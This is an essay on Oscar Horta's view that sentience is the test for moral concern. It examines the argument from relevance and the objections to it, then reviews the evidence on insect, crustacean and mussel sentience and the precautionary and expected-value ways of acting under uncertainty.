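# Oscar Horta on invertebrate sentience and the limits of moral concern

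## Why Horta makes sentience the test for moral concern

Oscar Horta, born in Vigo in 1974, is a Spanish moral philosopher who writes mainly about what humans owe to other animals. He received his doctorate from the University of Santiago de Compostela in 2007 with a thesis on speciesism, co-founded the animal advocacy organisation Animal Ethics in 2012, and became a professor at Santiago in 2018. His first book in English, *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), is his own translation of a book he published in Spanish in 2017. In it he calls himself "an animal activist and moral philosopher". Sandøe (2023), reviewing the book, sees the activist in the way Horta addresses the reader as "you" and tries to provoke, and the philosopher in his jargon-free arguments, which use more than 40 thought experiments.

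Horta holds that every sentient being deserves moral consideration. This claim is familiar, though contested, when applied to pigs and chickens. But it isn't limited to particular species, so it covers any being that is sentient, and nobody knows exactly which beings are. Insects and mussels are among the hard cases. Before asking which of them qualify, we need to know why sentience should be the test.

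Sentience here means the capacity to have positive or negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Moral consideration means taking a being's interests into account for its own sake when deciding how to act. In an article for Oxford Public Philosophy, Horta says that a view does not grant animals moral consideration if it protects them only because humans benefit. By that standard, a beekeeper who treats her hives for mites purely to save the honey crop for her customers is not giving the bees moral consideration.

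In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta (2010) defines the third term, speciesism, as unjustified worse consideration or treatment of those whom we do not classify as members of a given species. He deliberately leaves the discriminator's reasons out of the definition. A Ku Klux Klan member who looks down on non-Europeans because of their supposedly less developed culture is still a racist, and likewise someone who wrongly disregards animals because they lack language is still a speciesist. The favoured species does not have to be our own, so unjustly preferring pandas to crustaceans is also speciesist.

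In *Is Speciesism Wrong by Definition?* (2019), François Jaquet argues against defining speciesism as unjustified, because we could then no more debate whether it is justified than whether murder is illegal. Horta does define speciesism this way, but he uses "anthropocentrism" as a neutral term for treating nonhumans worse and asks whether that is justified. He therefore allows the same debate under another name, and his disagreement with Jaquet is mostly about vocabulary.

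### The argument from relevance

Horta has several arguments against anthropocentrism. In the best known, the argument from species overlap, he points out that whatever ability or relationship one picks to distinguish humans from other animals, some humans lack it. This is a problem for people who limit moral concern to humans, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be. The argument from relevance is meant to establish that.

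In the second chapter of *Making a Stand for Animals*, Horta defines sentience, argues that it should determine who gets moral consideration, and examines the evidence about which animals have it. Lariguet (2019), reviewing the Spanish edition, *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, calls sentience the heart of Horta's ethics and credits him with a strong intuition that talk of harm and benefit makes sense because a being can suffer the one and enjoy the other. Horta devoted a 2018 paper, *Moral Considerability and the Argument from Relevance*, to the argument. Faunalytics, in *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, summarises the paper as concluding that sentience is both sufficient and necessary for full moral considerability.

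An unsigned page from his organisation, Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance*, lays the reasoning out in six steps. In paraphrase:

1. We should base our decisions on what is relevant to their effects.
2. To consider someone morally is to take account of how our decisions can harm or benefit them.
3. What is relevant to harming or benefiting someone is their capacity to undergo harm or benefit.
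4. So we should consider those who have that capacity.
5. The beings that have it are the sentient ones.
6. So we should consider sentient beings.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which says what moral consideration is for. We have reason to consider how a decision affects someone only if it can go well or badly for them. Someone choosing between two novels, for example, has no reason to ask how the choice will affect a stranger abroad, because it won't. If this is right, it is hard to see why intelligence or friendship should be required for moral consideration. These traits change how things can go badly for someone, since a person who understands a threat can dread it and a person with friends can lose them. But a creature without intelligence or friends can still be in pain. Animal Ethics compares using such traits to decide who counts to giving driving licences to the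 unemployed and unemployment benefit to people who can drive.

According to the argument, sentience is sufficient for moral concern because a being that can feel better or worse has a stake in what we do. Step five adds that sentience is necessary, because without experience there is nobody for whom the outcome is good or bad, and so nothing to take into account. Philosophers call the combined view sentientism. In van der Deijl's wording, a being without sentience has no moral status, and sentience confers at least a basic one. The claim that sentience is necessary is much easier to dispute than the claim that it is sufficient.

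In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Horta grants that the argument's strength "rests on a hypothesis", namely that moral relevance should correspond to what is in fact relevant to harm and benefit. He thinks many of us would feel compelled to accept this. An opponent could still reject it, without basing moral concern on irrelevant factors, by saying that morality concerns more than harm and benefit.

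The 2018 paper answers her by distinguishing value relevance from moral relevance. Value relevance concerns who can receive something good or bad, and which actions cause them to receive it. Moral relevance concerns what is right or wrong. In Faunalytics' example, a dog can feel pain, so hitting the dog causes it something bad and is wrong for that reason. Here the moral judgment depends directly on value. The dependence is indirect when someone refuses to torture one being in order to save others. Adding up the harms might favour the torture, but the refusal would make little sense if torture were not terrible for its victim. Sometimes people also condemn an act that harms no one, and then their judgment does not depend on value at all.

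The argument therefore does not assume that morality is a matter of adding up consequences, and someone who believes in inviolable rights can also accept it. It fails to persuade only those who think moral consideration has nothing to do with what is good or bad for anyone, which is an odd view of a practice of attending to others' interests.

### No tiers of beings

The argument from relevance, however, settles only which beings deserve moral concern, so one can accept it and still hold that some of them count more than others. Shelly Kagan, for example, defends a hierarchy in which animals count but people count more.

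Horta replies by attacking the notion of moral status, on which hierarchies rely. In *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should Be Abandoned*, Horta (2017) reviews how philosophers use the term. Some identify moral status with an interest in living or a capacity for wellbeing, which he thinks makes it an arbitrary and irrelevant criterion. Others use it to mean only moral consideration, in which case the term is trivial and confusing. Kagan and most defenders of human priority need a stronger notion, one that justifies counting one interest for less than another of equal weight because of whose it is.

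Horta argues that this licence has implications its holders would not want. If our cognitive capacities are so valuable that they give us a higher status, then exercising them should take priority over our own wellbeing. Few people would accept a miserable life spent playing chess for that reason. The idea of full moral status also allows for "status monsters", a phrase that recalls Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that everyone must give way to it. A status monster would presumably be a being whose capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a mouse's. It would be entitled to discount our interests if superior capacities entitle us to discount the mouse's.

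Defenders of the ordinary view also face a problem. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds that no existing account fully manages to give infants and cognitively impaired humans full moral status while withholding it from most animals. This problem may have a solution, so it is not yet a reason to drop the concept of moral status, but it does mean that the theory Horta gives up was already incomplete.

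Without tiers, the remaining principle is equal consideration, which means that interests of equal weight count equally, whoever has them. Horta's 2010 paper describes two patients, one with liver disease and one with a heart condition, whose lives are in equal danger. Considering them equally means giving each the treatment that patient needs, which requires first finding out what is wrong and how serious it is. A bee's interests also have to be assessed first, and they may be smaller than a human's. If the bee feels anything, it may feel it faintly, and it may lose less by dying than a person does. Once those estimates are made, equal consideration rules out discounting its interests further because it is a bee.

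According to Faunalytics' account of the 2018 paper, the interests of intellectually complex beings are not always more significant, because these beings also have more interests that are not vital. The human wish for cheaper honey, for example, is a small interest.

Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, denies that a single undifferentiated notion of sentience can ground equal moral standing for all sentient animals. Cochrane (2026), in *In Defence of Sentient Rights*, addresses the related objection that sentience comes in degrees and so cannot support rights of equal value. This objection is less of a problem for Horta than for theories of equal standing, because on his account degrees of sentience can be reflected in the size of a being's interests, and interests of the same size count equally. Equal political standing would need a separate defence.

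### Backbones, plants and species

A backbone might be evidence of something that matters, if only vertebrate nervous systems produce experiences, but having one is not what makes pain bad. So anyone who protects fish and ignores crabs has to justify the difference by what fish and crabs can feel. As an example of how easily people miss this, Horta cites the philosopher Edwin Hettinger, who wrote that critics of speciesism could consistently object to raising calves for veal while accepting commercial shrimp farming. On Horta's criterion, that depends entirely on whether shrimps are sentient. Horta adds that invertebrates tend to face several prejudices at once, because they are not human, not large, and often not rare or pretty. He includes many invertebrates in moral concern, and would include artificial conscious entities if any came to exist.

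By the same criterion, Horta excludes sponges, even though they are animals, because they have no nervous system. The criterion also excludes plants, as long as they have no experiences.

Horta excludes species from moral concern for a different reason. A species is a group, and a group need not share its members' properties, just as the set of all triangles is not itself triangular. The lynx species cannot suffer as individual lynxes can, so concern for individuals gives no reason to value a lynx's life above a common cat's. As an example of putting species before individuals, Horta cites the killing of ruddy ducks to stop them mating with endangered white-headed ducks. The individual birds die for the sake of an idea about how their species should turn out. Ecosystems have no experiences either, so on this view draining a wetland matters because of its effects on the sentient animals living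 there, and it may matter enormously.

### Can something have interests without feeling anything?

Biocentrists, who extend moral consideration to all living things, think sentience is too narrow a test. A tree can flourish or wither, so drought is bad for it and rain is good for it, whether or not it feels either. If drought is literally bad for the tree, step five of the argument is false.

Animal Ethics replies by asking readers to imagine being alive but irreversibly unconscious. You would notice nothing that happened to you, and still being alive would make no difference to you. On this account, experience makes life worth having, and biological functioning matters as the means to it. When a biocentrist says that something is "good for the tree", this then looks more like saying that something is "good for the engine". Horta made a similar point about species in 2010. People can speak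 of a species' "interests" and mean its continued existence or large numbers, but this is a metaphor for something quite unlike the interests of a being that feels.

The page's further claim that what we never experience might as well never have happened to us is too strong. Many philosophers think that a betrayal harms its victim even if she never learns of it. Two of the three accounts of wellbeing that Faunalytics lists, satisfied preferences and objective goods such as achievement and knowledge, allow for such harms. But Horta needs only the claim that a being with no experiences at all has no welfare. That claim excludes the tree and is compatible with unfelt harms to beings who do have experiences. It is still an intuition about cases, though, and a biocentrist who holds that an organism pursues ends of its own, as no engine does, can reject it.

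### What if consciousness does not matter?

The philosopher François Kammerer raises a different objection. He targets phenomenal consciousness, the mental states that there is something it is like to be in, which is what makes sentience seem important. A forum summary of his case, *Ethics without sentience*, stresses that it depends on materialism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness either doesn't exist or differs radically from how it seems from the inside, and that either way it can't have the moral importance people give it. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung reconstructs two arguments for this conclusion and answers both.

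The indeterminacy argument concerns how we apply the word "conscious". Suppose that consciousness in humans consists in global broadcasting, the process that makes a piece of information available across the brain's different systems. A rabbit's brain does something partly similar. Following Peter Carruthers, Kammerer says that no fact settles whether it is similar enough to count as consciousness, because we based the concept on our own case and nothing determines how far it extends beyond that. If no fact settles the question for rabbits, one is unlikely to settle it for ants. But a creature's moral status should not depend on an arbitrary choice of words, so sentience cannot be its basis.

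Dung replies that widespread indeterminacy follows only from "type-B" physicalism, which says that consciousness is physical but that we don't conceive of it in physical or functional terms. If our ordinary beliefs about consciousness do have physical or functional content, such as the belief that a creature reporting an object is usually conscious of it, then they help determine what the word refers to, much as "clear, odourless liquid" helps determine what "water" refers to. Some borderline cases will remain, but any rival basis for moral status, such as rationality or having preferences, will have them too. We already accept borderline cases in ethics. Perhaps one ought to give $10 a month to charity and has no duty to give $1 million, but no particular cent marks where the duty stops.

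Dung admits that this reply fails if type-B physicalism is the better theory. He recommends rejecting type-B physicalism partly because keeping it would mean giving up either sentientism or determinate moral status. This argument is unlikely to persuade a philosopher who holds type-B physicalism for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Kammerer's introspective argument concerns whether we are justified in believing that pain is bad. We believe this chiefly because pain seems bad when we feel it. But if materialism is right, introspection misleads us about consciousness by presenting it as non-physical, so Kammerer questions whether we should trust it about badness. Without that support, he says, the belief is on a par with other confident moral impressions, such as those the ancient Greeks had about slavery. The argument bears on Horta's case because step five asks readers to reflect on what makes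 their own lives go well or badly. Dung answers that introspection errs specifically when it suggests that consciousness could not be physical. "I am in pain" doesn't imply this, and physicalists agree that people know when they are in pain. "Consciousness matters" doesn't imply it either, because a physical state could be bad.

This is the more convincing of Dung's replies, and it does not depend on a particular version of physicalism. But it supports a weaker claim than Horta's. Dung defends only "weak" sentientism, the thesis that consciousness is among the things that matter, and takes no position on whether it is the only one. Critics of sentientism have proposed strong preferences, understood without reference to experience, as an alternative basis for moral concern. If they are right, sentience is not necessary for a being to have a claim on us, though an insect that can suffer would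 still have one.

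## What counts as evidence that an insect or a mussel is sentient

Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly. We infer it in other people from what they tell us, and in dogs from their wincing, their limping and their brains, which are much like ours. An ant can't talk and has a very different brain, so the inference is harder. Villamor (2021), in *The Suffering of Invertebrates*, asks at least for consistency. If we conclude that a mammal felt pain because it recoiled from an electric shock, we should conclude the same about a crab that reacts the same way, unless some other difference between them matters.

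The detailed criteria discussed here come from unsigned Animal Ethics pages, so they are the organisation's and not necessarily Horta's. Animal Ethics' *Criteria for recognizing sentience* lists three kinds of evidence: behaviour, evolution and physiology.

### Behaviour, evolution and physiology

Animal Ethics counts cries and grimaces as evidence, but puts more weight on an animal's general behaviour. Many animals face very varied situations and have to respond suitably to each. Pleasant and unpleasant experiences could make this possible by motivating them to seek some things and avoid others, and the organisation thinks such flexibility is hard to explain without consciousness. If an animal avoids fire after one burn, the organisation takes this as a reason to think the animal has experiences, but not yet as a reason to think it can suffer.

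The evolutionary criterion starts from the energy that consciousness uses. The human brain uses up to 20% of the body's energy, and Animal Ethics attributes a large part of that to consciousness, although nobody has measured the share. Natural selection should therefore favour consciousness where it helps to guide action, and not in plants or fungi, which cannot move. A species is also probably conscious if it diverged recently from another species that is.

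Animal Ethics holds that physiology should settle whether an animal is sentient, because experience depends on physical structure, but nobody knows which structure. The organisation claims only that a centralised nervous system is necessary, meaning one that brings signals together and processes them in ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) or a brain. The knee-jerk reflex shows why this is plausible, since two neurons are enough to produce the kick and local circuits of this kind work without any experience. Octopuses behave in complex ways with brains organised quite differently from ours, which suggests that the centralised system need not resemble a vertebrate's. Nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage, and the body's own opiates are supporting evidence in animals that have a centralised system.

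Brain size is a poor guide to sentience. A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons and a human's about 86 billion. But Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*, a review of the neuroscience, cites a count of 59 distinct behaviours in honeybees and 22 in moose. Observers may have counted differently, but the mismatch also makes sense because large bodies need many more copies of the same circuits.

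Researchers disagree about what kind of brain an animal needs to be conscious. Some neuroscientists think it needs a cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, or something that works like one, which would exclude nearly all invertebrates. Bjorn Merker argues that the midbrain, an older structure, is enough, partly because children born with little or no cortex still show emotions. Critics reply that most of these children have some cortex left. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extend Merker's argument to insects, whose brains, like the midbrain, combine information from the senses into a single map of the surroundings.

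Physiology can rule out sentience in some animals but can't yet confirm it in any insect, so most of the evidence has to come from behaviour.

### From bees to mosquitoes

A honeybee returning to the hive performs a waggle dance to show other bees where to find food. Animal Ethics takes such behaviour as a sign that bees have experiences. Mosquitoes behave much more simply, it says, but their nervous systems are built in a similar way, so if bees are conscious, mosquitoes probably are too. The organisation admits that this doesn't follow automatically, because insects differ from one another more than mammals do. Perhaps only bees, wasps and ants are conscious, or perhaps all insects are and bees have more vivid experiences. It thinks the second possibility is more likely, since insects differ less in their physiology than in their behaviour.

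Animal Ethics argues that bees are probably conscious because they behave in complex ways, and that mosquitoes probably are too because they have similar nervous systems. One could use the same similarity to argue that mosquitoes are probably not conscious because they behave so simply, and that bees are therefore probably not conscious either and must dance by some unconscious mechanism. Animal Ethics prefers to start from bees because a conscious being may well behave simply, whereas an unconscious one seems unlikely to behave in complex ways.

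The claim about simple behaviour is clearly right, since someone with a toothache can be in pain while sitting still. The claim about complex behaviour is much less certain, and the preference for starting with bees depends on it.

Animal Ethics' own evolutionary criterion may also count against sentience in mosquitoes. If they can survive on simple behaviour, consciousness would waste energy, and selection should have removed it. The organisation uses the same reasoning to cast doubt on sentience in mussels. To maintain that mosquitoes are sentient, it has to argue either that their kinship with bees outweighs this reasoning or that mosquitoes and their relatives behave in more complex ways than they seem to. Recent research on flies supports the second answer.

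### Experiments on insects

Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience* (2021), a review of the behavioural evidence, found that most of the experiments were recent and that most studies covered only a few species. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps, particularly for insects.

One of the best-known experiments tests whether bees will tolerate heat to get better food. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees from eight colonies forage, one at a time, among four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and each pair had its own colour. After a first round at room temperature, the researchers heated the pair that always held 40% to 55 °C.

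When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them cut that pair's share of feeding visits from 50% to 30%. But the weaker the sugar in the other feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. The sugar concentration in the other feeders made more difference when the 40% feeders were hot than when they were not (p = 0.039, which is significant but not by a wide margin). The bees also learned to choose feeders by colour or position. Landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, which suggests that the bees had stopped testing each feeder. A leg reflex could not produce a choice that depends on memory. Gibbons and colleagues regard the result as consistent with pain but not formal proof of it.

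Trade-offs of this kind are one of eight criteria that Jonathan Birch's team developed for a 2021 report to the British government. Four concern the nervous system: nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, connections between the two, and responses to painkillers or similar drugs. The other four concern behaviour: trade-offs, tending wounds, advanced forms of learning about harm, and seeking out painkillers when injured. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 studies and applied the criteria to six insect orders. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results: adult flies and cockroaches met six of the criteria, and adult bees, wasps and ants met four.

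*Six-legged suffering*, in The Biologist, points out that Diptera, the order of flies, includes mosquitoes. So although mosquito sentience is supposedly doubtful, their order scored higher than the one that includes bees.

This doesn't mean that flies are more likely to be sentient than bees. Laboratories have studied some species of flies and cockroaches heavily, and the reviewers found no adult insect that had clearly failed a test. The bees' score has since risen because of new research. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), researchers touched one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C and checked whether the bees groomed that antenna in particular. They count the result as meeting a fifth criterion for bees, wasps and ants, which is enough for "strong evidence" on Birch's scale.

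The scores do help with mosquitoes, however. Anyone who wants to argue that mosquitoes are sentient can now start from fruit flies, which are much more closely related to mosquitoes than bees are, though this is still an inference from one species to another.

Animal Ethics suggests that natural opiates in insects would strengthen the case for their sentience, but Crump and colleagues report that insects have no opioid receptors. In an earlier experiment, injured honeybees drank no more morphine than healthy ones. This result was once prominent evidence against insect pain, but it is unsurprising in animals without opioid receptors and is now little evidence either way.

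Two studies from 2026 extend the evidence to other insects. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, a team at the University of Sydney tested the same crickets with heat, a harmless touch and no contact on one antenna. The experiment was blinded to keep the observers' expectations from influencing the results. According to Newser, the crickets groomed the antenna twice as often after heat as in the other conditions, and for roughly four times as long. This looks like nursing a sore spot, because the crickets aimed the grooming at the affected antenna and continued after the probe was removed.

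Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for effects of injury that last for days. They amputated or burned one foot on some black garden ants, gave others a sham treatment, and then placed them all on a slowly heating plate. Each treatment had 70 to 100 ants. Four days later, ants with an amputated foot sped up at 36 °C, compared with 38 °C for uninjured ants. In people, such heightened sensitivity after an injury can be a sign of chronic pain.

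The results were mixed, though. Burned ants started to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants, but they sped up only at 40 °C, later than the uninjured ants did. There was only limited evidence that injured ants reacted more strongly to heat that was already harmful. Even a clear result would leave room for doubt. Vorjans and colleagues describe earlier work in which fruit flies that had lost a leg overreacted to mild heat for 21 days, because the injury had killed nerve cells that normally damp down the escape response. This is a lasting change in the central nervous system, and the flies needed their heads to complete the escape. But losing such cells could make an animal react more strongly without making it feel anything.

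### Spiders, mussels and jellyfish

Spiders are not closely related to insects, so kinship is weaker evidence that they are sentient. Animal Ethics argues that if insects are sentient, spiders probably are too, because insects' nervous systems are not much more complex than those of spiders and many insects behave in similar ways. There is little direct evidence. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) finds support for all six of its behavioural criteria in insects and crustaceans, but in spiders only for learning to avoid harm and for shedding limbs. As with the bees, this may partly reflect how little research has been done.

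The mussel is a much harder case. It has ganglia but no brain, and as an adult it stays attached to a rock. It can open and close its shell, but a simple mechanism linking stimulus to response would do this with fewer resources than consciousness would need. Animal Ethics thinks such behaviour is no more complex than a carnivorous plant's.

Animal Ethics also presents some evidence that bivalves, the group that includes mussels and oysters, are sentient. They have mechanisms similar to opiate receptors, and some have simple eyes. Their hearts speed up when predators threaten them, and mussels and oysters can detect sounds and vibrations. Animal Ethics acknowledges that none of this is strong evidence. Opiates may do something other than relieve pain in a mussel, and our own heart rates change without our noticing. The organisation's suggestion that an animal with eyes most plausibly experiences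 vision is also doubtful, because a bivalve could close its shell in response to a shadow without having any visual experience.

The evolutionary argument against mussel sentience is weaker for bivalves that move around. The European fingernail clam climbs weeds to find good feeding spots, and many young bivalves move about before they settle. If consciousness evolved to guide movement, these animals have more use for it than an adult mussel does.

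Animal Ethics concludes that the reasons for thinking bivalves are sentient are weaker than those for insects, but that we can't rule out bivalve sentience. It adds that nervous systems presumably became slightly centralised before they became centralised enough for consciousness. Animals at that intermediate stage may still exist, or they may all have died out. If any still exist, mussels are an obvious candidate.

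A jellyfish has a diffuse net of nerves and no head, so by this criterion it is probably not sentient. But the boundary is unclear. Animal Ethics' *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates* mentions an argument that jellyfish have some centralisation, and notes that starfish have a ring of nerves around the mouth that may be analogous to a brain.

### Does nociception show pain?

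Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli by the nervous system. On its page on criteria, Animal Ethics warns that nociception is not itself pain, because the signal has to reach a brain organised in the right way, and nobody knows what that way is. A few lines later, however, it concludes that we can "safely assume" an animal can suffer if it has nociception and a centralised nervous system. It reasons that nociception is a precondition for suffering in animals like us and has no other function.

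But nociception also serves to make animals pull away from danger, and it can do this without being felt. Villamor notes that this happens even in humans, and treats nociception as necessary for pain but not sufficient. Animal Ethics' own more recent report on crabs, lobsters and shrimps, *Sintiencia en crustáceos decápodos* (2026), also explains that nociceptors could work without anyone feeling anything, as a similar mechanism would in a robot.

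If nociception and a centralised nervous system were enough to establish sentience, we would have to call the nematode *C. elegans* sentient with confidence. This tiny worm has 302 neurons and a centralised nervous system, and researchers have found nociception in nematodes. Yet according to the organisation's own neuroscience review, it is doubtful that so small a system can even build a map of the world around it. It would be better to say that nociception makes pain possible, and to look for responses that a reflex can't explain.

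Some evidence of invertebrate sentience comes from experiments on crustaceans. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which crustaceans received shocks inside the dark shelters they depend on. They left, and kept avoiding the shelters long after the shocks had stopped, but were less likely to leave when they seemed to have more to lose by leaving. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which glass prawns groomed and rubbed an antenna treated with acid or alkali, and did so less if it had first received a local anaesthetic. The shelter experiments are better evidence, because a local anaesthetic can block the damage signal and so would reduce the grooming whether or not the prawn felt anything.

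Some insects seem not to mind injury, which sceptics can cite as evidence against insect pain. Grasshoppers go on feeding while a mantis eats them, and male mantises go on mating while their partners eat them. Gibbons and Sarlak (2020), in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates*, reply that the animal may be suppressing the pain or the response to it. Crump and colleagues observe that soldiers sometimes keep fighting with terrible wounds, and nobody concludes that soldiers can't feel pain. These insects' behaviour therefore doesn't prove that they feel no pain. But this defence would be less convincing if defenders of insect sentience counted every reaction to injury as evidence of pain and explained away every failure to react.

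### Adamo's robots

In *Do insects feel pain?*, the biologist Shelley Adamo (2016) points out that robots show more human "pain-like" behaviour than insects do. If a machine can behave this way without feeling anything, the behaviour is poor evidence of feeling. Adamo also holds that we don't know what signs would reveal the emotional side of pain in an insect.

This objection challenges the main assumption of the argument from bees to mosquitoes, that complex behaviour is unlikely without consciousness. It also applies to the bumblebee experiment, from which Crump and colleagues infer that bees weigh heat against sugar in a mental "common currency", a role that pleasure and pain plausibly play in humans. But a short computer program could assign heat a negative value and sugar a positive one, add them up and choose the feeder with the higher total.

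In its review of the behavioural evidence, Animal Ethics accepts that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an animal is sentient, but argues that insects, unlike robots, share an evolutionary history with animals we already know to be conscious. This is a good reply as far as robots are concerned. A robot that flinches like a person does so because an engineer built it to. Nobody designed bees to look as if they were in pain, so their behaviour needs another explanation, and we know that feeling explains such behaviour in at least one branch of the animal kingdom.

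It is less good at showing that insects are conscious. Villamor describes the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates as a type of worm, and the two lines had separated by the Cambrian explosion, roughly 500 million years ago. If that worm felt nothing, insects and vertebrates acquired their flexible behaviour separately, possibly by different means.

Another reply is that the case rests on many indicators together. Crump and colleagues compare an injured dog that limps, licks its wound and avoids the place where it was hurt. No single sign proves that the dog is in pain, but together they make it very likely. In insects, the signs may not be independent. An unfeeling control system that can weigh heat against sugar might also learn from harm and protect an injured antenna, in which case meeting three criteria would be little more evidence than meeting one. The evidence for the dog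 is also stronger because its brain is like ours. Adamo's objection therefore means that meeting six of eight criteria doesn't imply anything like a 75% chance of sentience, though it doesn't show that insects feel nothing.

The philosopher DeGrazia considers whether insects might be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. They would then have experiences but not be sentient in Horta's sense. Animal Ethics replies in its report on crustaceans that, as far as anyone knows, no animal has only neutral experiences. The report's evolutionary criterion suggests why. If consciousness is worth the energy it uses because it motivates animals, an insect with only neutral experiences would use that energy for no benefit.

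## How to act under uncertainty, and how much vast numbers matter

Farmers, pest controllers and legislators have to make decisions about insects without knowing whether insects feel anything. Horta's criterion doesn't cover what to do when nobody knows whether a being meets it. If they ignored insects until there was proof, every doubt would count against the animal. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to waiting for proof.

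### Precaution and its price

Under the precautionary approach, we protect a being once the evidence of its sentience passes some threshold short of proof. Jonathan Birch, whose team drew up the eight criteria for pain, adapted the idea to animal protection law in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he suggests that we ask whether a being is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

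In an article for Oxford University Press (2024), Birch recalls that until the 1980s surgeons routinely operated on newborns without anaesthesia, because they doubted that newborns could feel pain and worried about the risks of the drugs. Researchers then found that operating without anaesthesia caused massive stress responses and lasting developmental damage, so anaesthesia was far safer. Birch concludes that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. But precaution is unusually easy to justify in this case, because the babies were better off with anaesthesia even if one ignores their pain.

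Adamo, who raised the objection about robots, also points out that precaution with insects can cost money and burden research, though she still recommends handling them carefully. Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, call these costs the "price of precaution". They argue that to justify a precaution, one has to show that it is better than the other precautions one could take with the same time and money.

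Sometimes protecting insects that may be sentient takes little effort. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments, which took a few extra minutes. Someone buying a tie can choose a synthetic one over silk. Knutsson and Munthe are less convinced by proposals such as turning lawns into gravel to reduce the number of invertebrates that might suffer there, because the same effort could help animals that are clearly sentient.

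With a threshold, two animals with almost the same evidence can also fall on either side and receive opposite treatment, while an animal far above it gets no more protection than one just above. Birch's second category softens this problem, since an animal that isn't yet a candidate can still be a priority for research. *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*, a paper by Carranza Pinedo (2026) in The Philosophical Quarterly, examines how closely precaution should follow the evidence.

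### Multiplying by the probability

The expected-value approach has no threshold. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo describes it as multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were.

Take an invented farm with 1 billion larvae. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are sentient, and that each larva, if sentient, has a moral weight of 0.01 chickens, so that 100 larvae count as much as one chicken. Then:

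1,000,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 2,000,000 chicken-equivalents

If the chance of sentience is 0.1%, the result is 10,000. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A precautionary threshold between 0.1% and 20% would protect the larvae in the first case but not in the second. The expected-value approach gives them some weight in both.

The 2 million figure is an average over two very different possibilities. Larvae of one species are presumably either all sentient or all not, so the farm contains either 10 million chickens' worth of welfare or none. Someone who most fears allowing a catastrophe will want to protect the larvae, while someone who most fears wasting her efforts will help chickens, because protecting the larvae has an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Zuradzki, commenting on Birch's framework, asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion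 because they can recommend different policies.

The number of larvae is the easiest input to find, since the farmer can estimate it. The probability of sentience is much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to turn the experimental evidence into a percentage. The moral weight is probably the least known. To estimate it, one has to suppose that a larva feels something and then say how much. Knutsson and Munthe find little knowledge and much speculation on this question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the capacity to suffer depends on having sophisticated desires and expectations, which would make an insect's weight very small. The biologist Donald Broom thinks that a given pain may sometimes be worse for a fish than for a human. It isn't even obvious how to count subjects, since one could argue that an elephant counts as many if its brain contains many structures resembling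 an ant's brain.

Even a correct moral weight would not settle every choice. In a 2020 interview with the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies how to widen moral concern, Horta imagines a pig that can feel more intense pain than a crab. The crab is in the worst pain it can feel, the pig is in mild pain, and we can relieve only one. By his principle of equal consideration, the pig's greater capacity is no reason to choose it. So the figure of 2 million chicken-equivalents estimates how much welfare may be at stake on the farm, but not whether the larvae are suffering or what it would cost to help them.

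### Character, and where Horta stands

Knutsson and Munthe propose asking about character as well as action. A decent person, they argue, notices that fish and insects may matter and is cautious about how she treats them. She can have this disposition without knowing any of the numbers above. If the manager of the larvae farm had it, she would at least want to know how her larvae die, though she still wouldn't know from it how much to spend on a better method. Knutsson and Munthe accept that their view gives less specific guidance, and offer it as a complement to the other approaches.

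Some writers class Horta's *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) as expected-value reasoning. They say such arguments typically make conservative assumptions about how likely insects are to be sentient and how much they feel, then conclude that insects matter anyway because there are so many of them.

Horta's remarks to the Sentience Institute mostly fit this description. Asked whether wild animals will matter much in the far future, he supposes that the chance of large-scale wild animal suffering then is only 5%. He says the cause should still receive support in proportion to that percentage, which would be more than it gets now. Horta takes small probabilities seriously here, but he doesn't quite follow the expected-value approach. A strict follower of it would give her next dollar to whichever cause does the most good with it, so she might give all her money to address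 a 5% risk, or none.

Horta is closer to Knutsson and Munthe when it comes to changing other people. In the second part of the interview, published as Sentience Institute's *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), he says that Animal Ethics focuses more on attitudes than on behaviour. It would rather spread concern for unfamiliar forms of sentience than reduce the number of animals that people exploit next year.

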